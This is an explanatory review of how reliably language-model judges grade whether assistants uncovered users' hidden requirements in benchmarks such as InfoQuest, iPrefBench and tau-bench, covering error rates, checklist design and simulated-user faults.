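# How reliably language models judge whether a dialogue met hidden requirements

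## Hidden requirements, checklists and model judges

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to write replies. People often leave out something that matters when they ask an assistant for help. They might ask for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget, or for help with a document without saying whether they want a translation or a summary. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked at 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The language models they tested on such queries asked a follow-up question less than 11% of the time, and the larger models were not clearly better than the smaller ones.

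Some benchmarks measure whether an assistant finds out what the user has left unsaid. The tester withholds a hidden requirement, which is a need, constraint or fact about the user that the assistant must discover or satisfy. A second language model then reads the conversation and decides, point by point, whether the assistant did so. The benchmark's scores depend on these decisions, so anyone who relies on the scores needs to know how often the second model is wrong.

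### One conversation, four parts

In an invented example, a user writes that she is starting a degree in the autumn and would like help choosing a laptop. She does not mention that she can spend at most 600 euros. The assistant asks what she will study, and she answers architecture. It recommends a 1,400-euro laptop with a strong graphics card and clearly explains why architects need such a card. She thanks the assistant and the conversation ends.

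The assistant here is the tested assistant, the system whose ability the benchmark is meant to measure. No real student took part. Another language model, the simulated user, played her from written instructions that contained the 600-euro limit and told it to mention the limit only if the assistant asked. The tester also wrote a checklist, a set of yes/no questions about the conversation. Each question is one checklist item (many papers call it a rubric or a criterion):

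- Did the assistant ask what the user needs the laptop for?
- Did the assistant ask about the user's budget?
- Does the recommended laptop cost 600 euros or less?

The last part is the judge, the language model that reads the conversation and answers the items. Its answers are called verdicts, and the correct ones here are yes, no and no. Someone who read the conversation without knowing about the 600 euros could easily think the advice was excellent, so for the third item the judge needs information that the assistant never had.

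Published benchmarks implement the four parts differently. Zhang and colleagues remove details from complete queries, so they know exactly what is missing. Their simulated user reveals a detail only when the assistant's question matches it, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 101 scenarios, in which the tested assistant interviews a simulated client about a website the client wants. The judge goes through the interview turn by turn to determine which unstated requirements have been revealed.

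*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that operate a phone for the user. A typical request is to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The assistant can work out the restaurant from past reservations, but only the user can supply the time and the number of guests. The judge receives a record of what the assistant did, with screenshots, the user's profile and the hidden details of the task. It then marks each checklist item pass or fail. A task has about five items on average and counts as a success only if all of them pass. The best assistant tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 47.7% of tasks.

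### Why a model does the grading

Conversations are harder for a program to grade than multiple-choice tests because, as de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025) observe in *InfoQuest*, they have no predefined correct sequence of questions. One assistant might ask the student what she wants to spend. Another might describe laptops in three price bands and ask which band suits her. Both find out about her budget, but a program that searches for the word "budget" might miss both. The same program would pass an assistant that said good laptops exist for every budget but asked nothing.

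*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of model judges, made the same case for open-ended questions in general. Because these questions have no reference answers, it is extremely hard to write rules that grade the replies, and older measures that score a text by its similarity to a reference answer do not work.

Zheng and colleagues treat human grading as the gold standard, but they also call it "exceptionally slow and costly". For *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue systems, twelve computer scientists each rated 60 dialogue samples on only two qualities, which took them 56 minutes on average. Because three people rated each sample, 240 samples took about eleven hours of skilled work. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) puts the human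 labour of marking up a one-hour transcript at an hour and a half or more, or roughly $25, compared with less than $1 for a model. Labelling costs far more in specialist subjects. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer doctors who label medical answers.

Checklist verdicts from a model are very cheap by comparison. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, paid about $0.51 for 819 yes/no verdicts on students' chemistry answers, or well under a tenth of a cent each. Those answers averaged some 120 words, and a ten-turn conversation would cost more to judge, but hardly enough to change the comparison. Models can also be faster. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a model judge answered three yes/no questions about notes on support calls about 15 times faster than the human annotators. A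 model is therefore almost the only practical choice for a developer who wants to rerun a benchmark after every change to an assistant.

### Three ways to grade

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can grade conversations. In pairwise comparison, the model sees two answers and picks the better one. In the second method, it sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In the third, it sees one answer with a checklist and marks each item yes or no.

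When a judge compares assistants in pairs, the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of assistants, so ten assistants make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Numerical scores avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the tester changes the judge. With a checklist, somebody has to write the items, and the judge can't credit anything they leave out.

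Hidden requirements nevertheless suit the checklist well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of grading schemes for language models, describes yes/no items as testing "whether" rather than "how much", and a checklist can test whether the assistant asked about money in this way. A pairwise comparison could not settle this, because one assistant still wins when both forget the student's budget. A score of 7 out of 10 is little better, since an assistant could get it by talking pleasantly but missing the budget, or by uncovering the budget clumsily.

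Most of the early research on bias in model judges concerns pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three judges tested, gave the same result in both orders in only 65% of cases, and most of its inconsistent choices favoured whichever answer came first. They also found that judges could prefer a needlessly long answer to a shorter one with the same content. Those judges are now obsolete, but the emphasis on pairwise comparison remains. Lin (2026) writes in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that the reliability of judges is still studied mostly through pairwise preferences, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which compares judges on a dozen biases, uses only pairwise tests.

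Not all of these findings carry over to checklists. A judge that reads a single conversation cannot favour an answer for its position, because it has no second answer to compare. Other biases seem to shrink when judges don't compare answers in pairs. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The change flipped about 35% of the judges' pairwise preferences, but only 9% of the outcomes when the judges scored each answer separately on a seven-point scale. That experiment did not test yes/no items. Pombal and colleagues did, and found that judges still favoured their own output, but much less than in pairwise comparison.

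Checklists and scoring guides can also introduce their own biases. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked judges to pick a score from a written list of levels and found that some models favoured the levels at the top of the list and others favoured those at the bottom. The pairwise studies are therefore useful for identifying effects to check for in checklist verdicts, but not for estimating how large those effects will be.

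### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A judge can pass a checklist item that the assistant did not meet, which is a false pass, or fail one that it did meet, which is a false fail. If the laptop assistant had remarked that good machines exist at every price, and the judge counted this as a question about the budget, the result would be a false pass. If the assistant had asked about price in the middle of a long paragraph and the judge missed it, the result would be a false fail.

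The table below sorts 100 invented verdicts by what happened in the conversations and by what the judge decided.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 54 correct passes | 6 false fails | 60 |
| Truly not met | 12 false passes | 28 correct fails | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly met items that it passes, 54 out of 60, or 90%. Its specificity is the share of truly unmet items that it fails, 28 out of 40, or 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two rates in a worked illustration. The terms come from diagnostic testing and depend on which outcome counts as "positive". Here it is a met requirement, but in a study of safety violations it is usually the violation, which swaps the two figures. Some papers report the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. In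 this table, it is the share of unmet items that the judge passes, 12 out of 40, or 30%.

The more familiar figure is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which is 82% in the table. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that this figure depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge. If the same judge grades a weaker assistant that meets only 20 items in 100, it passes 18 of those 20 and 24 of the 80 unmet ones. Its accuracy drops to 74%, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The error in the reported score grows much more. The first assistant met 60% of its items and was scored at 66%, while the second met 20% and was scored at 42%.

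The weaker assistant is probably the more realistic of the two. Jin and colleagues tested seven models, and the best brought out only 32% of the unstated requirements, a figure that itself comes from a judge. When most requirements go unmet, the correct verdict is usually "no", so low specificity causes more errors than equally low sensitivity.

At the extreme, a judge that passes everything has perfect sensitivity and no specificity, and it reports a score of 100% for every assistant. Accuracy can fail to expose such a judge. On one item in the chemistry test of Rao and Callison-Burch, which nearly every student had met, the judge was right 93% of the time, and it could have reached the same figure by answering "met" without reading anything. (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that chance would produce, was zero on that item.)

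A tester who compares judges by accuracy can also choose the wrong one. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained a safety violation. The first judge missed 20 of the violations and the second missed 36. The second was still more accurate, at 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which puts the first judge ahead by 81% to 75%.

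The effect of a given error rate also depends on how the benchmark combines the verdicts. Under Ning and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, one false fail turns a success into a failure. If the errors of the judge in the table were independent, it would pass all five items of a perfectly completed five-item task only 59% of the time. It would also pass a five-item task with one unmet item about one time in five. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misreads a conversation may well get several items wrong together. In that case, fewer perfect tasks would fail than this calculation implies.

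## When a dialogue counts as having met a hidden requirement

Sensitivity and specificity are meaningful only if somebody knows which items were actually met. In the laptop buyer's case this was easy to tell, because the items were plain and the conversation was short. Real checklists also include items such as whether the assistant "considered" cultural differences or "addressed" a language barrier. Two careful readers can disagree about such items even if neither has misread the conversation.

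*InfoQuest*, the benchmark by de Oliveira and colleagues, is a good case to study because they published the judge's prompt, the rules for the simulated user and a complete example.

### How InfoQuest works

Each scenario starts from three personas, which are one-line descriptions of people. A language model is given the personas and writes a one-sentence request for help that the first or second person might send, but not the third. In the published example, the first is a social media influencer who posts about mental health, the second is an international student at Dandini Campus, and the third is a zoning officer. The message asks for "a way to connect with more people who understand" what the writer is going through.

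The influencer and the student each have a hidden setting with a goal, an obstacle, five constraints and a checklist of five yes/no items. The student wants a circle of friends but has a full timetable and little money, struggles with the language, worries about cultural differences and doesn't know what the campus offers. The influencer wants to reach a wider audience without losing authenticity. The dataset has 500 opening messages with two settings each, which makes 1,000 scenarios.

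Gemini 2.0 Flash plays the user. It must write one short sentence at a time, each revealing at most one piece of information. If the assistant asks several questions at once, the user answers only the first. If the assistant sends something long and generic, the user objects without revealing anything. After two unproductive turns, the user starts giving hints.

After every assistant message, Selene 1 Mini, an open model made for grading, judges each of the five items on the checklist. For each item, it reads a description of the user (including the goal, the obstacle and the constraints) and, from the conversation, only the user's latest message and the assistant's latest reply. It writes a short justification and then answers yes or no. The simulated user learns which items are still open, and the conversation ends when all five have passed or after ten turns, so one conversation can involve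 up to fifty verdicts. The score adds up the progress made over the turns, to a maximum of five, which implies that an item stays passed once the judge has passed it.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested twelve models, all long superseded, on InfoQuest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, with an average of 4.39 items out of five in about eight turns, and Llama-3.1-8B came last, with 3.56 items in about nine. These scores are high given that the paper reports the assistants' most common failure was sending long generic lists of advice instead of asking questions. Even the weakest model passed 71% of its items, while the best model in Jin and colleagues' website interviews passed 32%. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly, partly because InfoQuest's user gives hints, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

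Comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones could settle the matter, but De Oliveira and colleagues left that to future work. The lead author's page about the benchmark lists nothing after a workshop presentation in March 2025, and no such comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026. The researchers chose Selene for its reported performance as an evaluator, and yes/no items because these gave the most consistent results in early trials, but consistent results can still be wrong.

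### Nine tips and a question about campus

The published judge prompt contains one worked example. In it, the assistant answers the opening message with nine tips: use hashtags on social media, join online communities, look for support groups, attend workshops, volunteer, see a counsellor, visit community centres, read books, and talk to family and friends. The judge is also given the description of the international student and must decide a single item: "Did the assistant identify potential campus resources for socializing?"

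Under the prompt, a reply counts as a "yes" if it fully meets the criterion, explicitly addresses the item, and is relevant to the user's context. A generic or incomplete reply counts as a "no". The paper does not include the judge's verdict.

The right answer is surely no, because none of the nine tips mentions a campus and the assistant has not found out that the user is a student. But four of the tips suggest support groups, workshops, volunteering and counselling, which this student could probably find on campus. Someone who has just read about a lonely student at Dandini Campus may therefore feel that the assistant has identified campus resources, especially as the item asks only for "potential" ones. The definition of "yes" makes this mistake easier, because the tips are relevant to the student's context even though the assistant has no way of knowing it.

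### Asked, learned, acted on or mentioned

Under the student's five items, the assistant should *identify* campus resources, *inquire* about the academic schedule, *consider* cultural differences, *provide* budget-friendly solutions and *address* the language barrier. Only the item about the schedule requires a question. An assistant could pass the other four without asking the student anything, although the benchmark is meant to test whether assistants ask.

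Behind verbs like these are four things that "met" can mean:

- **Asked:** the assistant put a question to the user about the requirement.
- **Learned:** the user told the assistant about the requirement.
- **Acted on:** the assistant's advice respects the requirement.
- **Mentioned:** the topic appears somewhere in what the assistant wrote.

Jin and colleagues use the first meaning, since their judge decides whether the interviewer's latest question targets a requirement that is still hidden. *LLMREI* (2025), a study of a chatbot that interviews people about the software they need, uses the second, counting requirements as fully or partly elicited. With the better prompt, the chatbot elicited up to 61% of requirements fully and another 13% partly. The price item in the laptop example uses the third. A judge that reads carelessly will apply the fourth, though nobody would choose it as a definition.

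The table applies the four meanings to one requirement, the student's shortage of money, in four invented conversations.

| What happens | Asked | Learned | Acted on | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tip in a list of nine is to look for free events | No | No | In one tip, by luck | Yes |
| The assistant asks about money, hears that there is little, and recommends an expensive club | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
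| The assistant asks five questions at once, with money last, and the user answers only the first | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The user brings up money unprompted and the assistant suggests free events | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "mentioned" criterion gives the same result every time, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good conversation from a bad one. The other three criteria give conflicting results in all four rows.

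An assistant can meet some hidden requirements just by guessing. The influencer and the student have little in common, but both are short of time and money. An assistant that always recommends cheap and quick options will suit both without finding out anything about either. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of ways model-based evaluation goes wrong, calls these "predictable secrets" and proposes measuring them by asking a model to predict the secret. In InfoQuest, a tester could show a model only the opening message, have it guess the constraints, and then drop or mark the items it often guesses.

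*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) deals with guessing in another way. An agent must draw up a plan and can question a human operator who knows things it does not. Some of these hidden items change the best plan. Others, which the paper calls twins, have the same form and sound just as important but make no difference to the plan. In one task, vehicle 2's return deadline is a twin because the same plan is best with or without it. An agent that asks about everything will uncover twins as readily as items that matter. The benchmark records what the operator disclosed before the first plan, so it can show whether the agent chose its questions well.

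InfoQuest's judge evaluates an assistant's question before the user has replied to it. If the judge passes the item at that point, the verdict stands even if the assistant then ignores the answer. A question in the assistant's tenth message can earn credit even though the conversation ends there, before the user can answer.

*From Questions to Decisions* scores the plan separately from the questions, and adds a control condition in which the agent receives all the hidden items at the start. If an agent still plans badly in that condition, better questions would not have fixed its plan. The same control would work for the laptop benchmark, where it would separate assistants that never ask about the budget from those that recommend a 1,400-euro machine even after reading "at most 600 euros".

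De Oliveira and colleagues describe five turns as ideal, with one targeted question for each item. Under their rules, the user's opening message reveals no facts and each later message reveals at most one, so the user has revealed at most four facts by the time the assistant sends its fifth message. If each item depends on a separate fact, an assistant that passes all five items in five turns has passed at least one before learning the relevant fact. Passing an item therefore cannot mean having learned the fact it depends on. Learning all five facts would take at least six turns.

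Some InfoQuest conversations ended successfully in fewer than five turns, which the paper attributes to long messages that dealt with several items at once. In those conversations, at least two items counted as met before the assistant could have learned of them, unless the simulated user broke its rules. An assistant that asks many questions at once then also scores best on efficiency.

Jin and colleagues' judge avoids this problem because it can name only one hidden requirement per message, so a message with five questions earns at most one credit. The simulated client also receives the judge's verdict and answers accordingly, so the interviewer normally hears about any requirement that counts as asked about.

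InfoQuest's example transcript shows GPT-4o-mini talking to a user who is evidently the influencer. The assistant answers every message with seven or eight tips, and its only questions are a few within the tips for the user to reflect on. Late in the conversation, the user says that the problem is not only time but also staying true to oneself, and the assistant responds with eight tips about authenticity. One of the influencer's checklist items is whether the assistant addressed brand authenticity. A judge that answers yes here has read the item correctly, even though the user brought up the requirement without being asked about it.

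A judge can also refuse credit in such cases. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests assistants that look things up with software tools. In one conversation, a simulated user wants to know when a basketball game will take place. The assistant fails to find out, and the user eventually states a date itself. The judge fails the assistant for never supplying the date.

The best meaning depends on the benchmark's purpose. "Asked" and "learned" suit a test of whether assistants seek information, and "acted on" suits a test of whether their advice is good. A single item should not mix them. InfoQuest's item on the student's schedule requires the assistant to inquire about it "to offer time management recommendations", so it is unclear whether an assistant that asks but recommends nothing has met the requirement. Separate items for asking and recommending would avoid this ambiguity.

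### Whether the judge credits the assistant with its own knowledge

As the campus example suggests, when an assistant says something vague that happens to fit the hidden requirement, the judge may fill in the missing part and credit the assistant with it. This can happen because the judge is given the requirement and the assistant is not.

The direct test would be to grade the same conversations with and without the hidden context and compare both sets of verdicts with human verdicts. No published study appears to have done this for hidden user requirements, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A judge given the student's circumstances might grade a generic list more harshly, because those circumstances show how little of the list fits.

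The closest evidence comes from giving judges other kinds of extra information. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges reference answers or scoring guides to help them pick the better of two replies. A reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0%. But when the researchers had a model rewrite the worse reply in each pair to superficially resemble the extra material, the reference answer lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 points. A generic tip that happens to touch on the student's situation resembles the hidden context in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody wrote the tip to deceive the judge and a user's circumstances are not a model answer.

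Hiding the context from the judge would also cause problems. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) asked three judges to check claims, first without the source documents and then with them. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. A judge that couldn't see the hidden 600-euro limit would have the same difficulty with the item about the laptop's price, which depends on that limit.

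A judge may not need to see the whole user profile. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, judges that saw only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as judges that saw all of it. If the same holds for user profiles, a judge deciding whether the laptop's price is acceptable needs the student's spending limit but not the student's background. For an "asked" item, such as whether the assistant asked about the budget, the judge doesn't even need to know what the budget is.

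Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, come close to this arrangement. They built a system that chooses which of several language models should answer each message in a conversation, and they use checklist verdicts to train and test it. Their judge gets the dialogue and the checklist but not the user's profile, and they instruct it not to infer or rationalize anything absent from the dialogue. But the checklist still reveals some of the profile. For example, one medical item is whether the doctor identified the patient's abdominal pain, diarrhoea and fever. They did not test the judge with the full profile, so the study does not show whether withholding it helped.

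Jin and colleagues' judge sees the list of requirements that are still hidden, so it could easily read them into the interviewer's words. Reassuringly, it had a false-positive rate of 0.00 when compared with human experts on 555 turns from real interviews. However, it only had to decide whether the latest utterance targeted something on the list, and it was reading interviewers' questions to a client. A judge could misread far more in a nine-point list of advice.

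### One reply, two users

InfoQuest already contains what a tester would need to measure the effect, because each opening message comes with two hidden settings. Before its first reply, the assistant has read only one sentence, which either the influencer or the student could have sent, so it cannot know which of them it is talking to.

The tester takes one such reply, for instance the nine tips, and the item about campus resources. The judge grades the same pair three times, once with the student's description, once with the influencer's and once with no description. If the judge marks the item as met only when given the student's description, it took the campus detail from that description and not from the assistant's reply.

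A changed verdict is easiest to interpret for items that require the reply to ask a question. Whether the reply asks about the academic schedule doesn't depend on who the user is, so if the verdict changes with the description of the user, one of the two verdicts is wrong. For items about the quality of the advice, a change can be legitimate, since a suggestion can suit the influencer and be useless to the student. The tester should therefore report the two kinds of items separately.

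A second version swaps the checklist as well as the description. One item on the influencer's checklist is whether the assistant suggested specific new platforms. The nine tips name seven platforms, including Instagram, Reddit and Discord, so someone reading the item literally would mark it as met. But the assistant never asked which platforms the influencer was already using, so it cannot know which would be new. The same nine tips might therefore earn a point on both the student's checklist and the influencer's, for reasons unrelated to finding out who the user was.

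Each condition would produce 5,000 verdicts if the tester used one reply per opening message (500 messages × two settings × five items). The tester would not need to run new conversations, because De Oliveira and colleagues released those of every model they tested, along with the judge's verdicts.

The test would miss a judge that passes every long list regardless of the description, because that judge would give the same verdicts in all conditions. People would still have to grade a sample of the replies to catch such a judge.

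A study by the research institute Ai2 is a partial precedent. Models answered 1,881 queries, and in one condition the evaluators received context about the user that the models did not have. Context made evaluators agree with each other more, and it could reverse the ranking of two models. However, the evaluators compared pairs of answers, and this condition was meant to reveal what models assume about users by default. It did not measure whether judges gave credit for things that an answer had left out.

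### Grading each turn or the finished conversation

InfoQuest's judge reads one exchange at a time. This keeps the text short, shows when each requirement was met and lets the benchmark stop a conversation that has succeeded. But one exchange may not be enough to judge some requirements. Suppose the assistant asks about the student's timetable in its second message and offers a plan for the week in its fourth. The item on the schedule requires both, so a strict judge would never mark it as met.

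Repeated grading can also err in the assistant's favour, because each further turn gives the judge another chance to wrongly pass an item, and later verdicts cannot reverse that pass. One InfoQuest result suggests that this effect is limited. When de Oliveira and colleagues let Falcon3-7B continue for 30 turns, its average score levelled off below five. If the judge had passed unmet items at random at any substantial rate, the score should have kept rising.

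*ToolTurns* shows that a judge can mistake real data for fabrication when it doesn't see earlier evidence. Each conversation contains three requests, and the judge sees only the part that belongs to the request it is grading. In one case, the assistant looked up a user's digital wallet and correctly reported cryptocurrency holdings of 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC. When the user then asked for a breakdown of the assets, the tool returned an empty list, and the assistant repeated the earlier figures. The judge labeled them fabricated because the lookup that had produced them was outside the part it saw.

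Gholami and colleagues point out that a wrong reason does not prove the verdict wrong, since the second lookup did come back empty. But the problem could affect their main results. All nine assistants did 2 to 16 percentage points worse on the second follow-up request than on the opening one, and the researchers cannot say how much of that decline comes from evidence the judge never saw.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead show the judge the whole dialogue so far and have it rescore the complete checklist after every turn. Each item gets 1 if the assistant has fulfilled it, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. The assistant's reward for a turn is the change in the total, which can be negative. This matters for requirements that an assistant can meet and later break. If the assistant recommends a 550-euro laptop and then talks the student into one for 900 euros, rescoring the whole conversation can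 remove the credit, whereas InfoQuest's scoring would keep it. Some of their items, such as whether the assistant avoided contradicting itself, can only be judged across several turns.

A judge given a longer text can still look at the wrong part of it. In another *ToolTurns* conversation, the user asked when a game would start and got an answer, but the assistant did not formally close the request. The conversation moved on to merchandise and food. The judge then compared the assistant's last answer, which was about food, with the question about the starting time.

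*Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark in which users clarify what they want over several turns, reports both single-turn and cumulative scores. Its checklists average 18 items. Two of its authors filled in the checklists by hand for 50 conversations and agreed with the judge 72% and 79% of the time. That check covered whole conversations, so it does not show whether the judge does better or worse on single turns.

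Until someone grades the same conversations both ways and compares the results with human verdicts, the meaning of the item is the best guide to how much of the conversation the judge needs. A judge can decide whether the assistant asked about a requirement from the question alone, but it needs the user's reply to decide whether the assistant learned anything. To decide whether the assistant acted on a requirement, the judge should read the final recommendation together with the earlier conversation.

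## Errors that come from the checklist or the simulated user

Suppose the laptop assistant does ask what the student can spend, and the simulated user answers that there is no limit, although its instructions set one of 600 euros. The assistant then recommends a 1,400-euro machine. The judge correctly marks the price item as failed, but the benchmark counts the simulated user's mistake against the assistant. A better judge would not fix this, and comparing the judge with human graders would not reveal it, because they would also mark the item as failed.

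### Faults in the checklist

In InfoQuest, a language model writes the checklist along with the rest of the hidden setting. The model is prompted to write items that assess how well the assistant "gathered critical information and provided a good solution". That wording may explain why some items test the assistant's questions, others test its advice, and the one about the student's timetable tests both.

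Park, Song and colleagues (2025) warn in *TRUEBench*, a benchmark for workplace assistants, that mixing criteria in one rubric item leads to inconsistent judgements. A mixed item also doesn't show which criterion the assistant failed. If the item is "Did the assistant ask about the budget and recommend a laptop within it?", an assistant that asked but ignored the answer gets the same "no" as one that never asked.

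The influencer's checklist printed in de Oliveira and colleagues' paper doesn't match the influencer's constraints. Two of the five constraints, limited time for researching platforms and platform engagement metrics, have no checklist item, so an assistant gets no credit for uncovering them. Another item requires the assistant to ask which platforms the influencer uses now, but the printed setting doesn't name any, so the simulated user has to make up an answer or dodge the question. The judge has no list of current platforms either, so it cannot check whether the assistant's suggestions are "new".

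The student's items have similar gaps. The setting does not list what Dandini Campus offers, so if the assistant recommends a particular club there, a grader with only this material cannot tell whether the club exists. The "budget-friendly" item gives no amount, while the laptop item is much easier to judge because it specifies 600 euros.

A good conversation may also give the assistant no reason to address a checklist item. An assistant could find the student a free weekly dinner that fits the timetable and still fail the item about language barriers because language never came up. Failing it is fair if the benchmark counts how many constraints the assistant handled, but not if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the student got good help.

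People write faulty checklists too. Park and colleagues had more than 40 annotators write requests and checklists, and found that such checklists can contain errors, omissions and unnecessary conditions. They had another model check for all three, and the annotators made repairs until no known defects remained. In one of their examples, from an older benchmark, the checklist for a translation into Chinese has two items, which require the response to contain only the translation and to write the numbers in Chinese. A translation that left out half the passage could pass both. These checklists are for written requests, but checklists for hidden requirements would have the same faults. RuVerBench, a test set for judges, removed about 6% of its source items as ambiguous or unverifiable.

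A tester can catch some faults before running any conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user reveals one at a time. To check that the splitting had lost nothing, they also gave a model all the pieces at once, ten times in order and ten times shuffled. They kept an instruction only if its average score in each condition was at least 80% of its score with the original wording.

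The control condition in *From Questions to Decisions*, which supplies every hidden fact at the start, could help identify faulty checklist items for hidden requirements. If a capable assistant still keeps failing an item, the item may be at fault. This would not work for items that test whether the assistant asks questions, since an assistant that already has all the facts has no reason to ask.

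### Faults in the simulated user

A simulated user can skew a verdict toward a pass or a fail. If it volunteers the 600-euro limit, the assistant can pass the price item without asking anything, but if it withholds the limit when asked, a diligent assistant may fail. The simulated user can also contradict its role, as in the opening example, or hint at whichever item is still open.

In InfoQuest's example transcript, the simulated user, an influencer, reveals one of the constraints unprompted. The influencer should only have objected to a list of seven tips, but says "I wish I had more time to just try everything". The rule about hints doesn't cover this, because no item on the influencer's checklist concerns time.

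Most published audits of simulated users concern *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service assistants by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), and its successor. A language model is given written instructions, such as to book a certain flight, and plays a customer. The assistant must find out what the customer wants and do it. *AURA* (2025) compared the customer's messages in 50 airline conversations with the instructions. In 11 conversations, the customer volunteered information, contradicted the instructions, left out details or misread something.

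*τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, had two annotators review each conversation and separate critical errors, which make the task impossible to complete, from benign ones. Laban and colleagues also inspected their own simulations, but their paper gives the number of conversations as 200 in one place and 100 in another.

| Audit | Conversations | With any simulated-user error | With a critical error |
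|---|---|---|---|
| *AURA*, airline | 50 | 22% | not reported |
| *τ²-Bench*, airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| *τ²-Bench*, retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| *τ²-Bench*, telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |
| Laban and colleagues, four tasks | 100 or 200 | not reported | about 2% (invalid for any reason) |

The two airline figures differ partly because different models played the customer, and partly because the *τ²-Bench* annotators also counted unnatural or inconsistent messages. The critical errors affect the scores more, because even a perfect assistant cannot score above 87% if 13% of conversations are impossible to complete.

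*τ²-Bench* attributes the lower error rate in telecom to that domain's design. The simulated customer has a mock phone and must check the phone's state through software, so it has fewer opportunities to make things up. A benchmark for hidden requirements could do the same by storing the spending limit in a data field that the simulated user must check before answering a question about money.

Laban and colleagues found that 96% of user messages revealed exactly one piece of the instruction. Errors put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of cases. But their simulated user only had to pick the next piece and reword it, which is far easier than playing a customer or a lonely student. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting conversations have a narrow structure and do not represent natural ones.

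### Simulated users compared with people

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce, but two large ones appeared in 2026.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same assistant throughout. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with some of them. The simulated customers tended to put more details in each message and to stay polite when things went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

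The extra detail is the most worrying difference for a test of hidden requirements, because it leaves the assistant less to find out. Better instructions may not be an easy fix. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite the prompt for one simulated user, that user's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of simulated user also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on the retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in the assistant.

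They also tested 18 of the tasks with people, three from each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from tasks that had never succeeded in five simulated runs to tasks that always had. The simulated success rate for these 18 tasks is therefore 50% by construction. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The averages are close because larger errors at individual difficulty levels cancel out. Tasks that had never succeeded in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks with a 60% simulated success rate succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Some of this is probably chance, since a task can fail five times in a row without being impossible.

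The people in both studies were also acting out written instructions, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from simulated ones.

### How a verdict changes the rest of the conversation

The judge's mistakes can also affect what InfoQuest's simulated user says next, because the simulated user is told which checklist items are still open. De Oliveira and colleagues instruct the simulated user to keep its messages vaguely related to all the open items and, if the assistant is stuck, to steer the assistant towards the next one.

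If the judge wrongly passes the item about campus resources after the nine generic tips, the item is no longer open, so the simulated user has no reason to hint at it again. The student may never mention that they don't know what the campus offers, and the assistant loses a chance to meet the requirement it was wrongly credited with. The false pass also counts as progress, which can delay the hints on other items.

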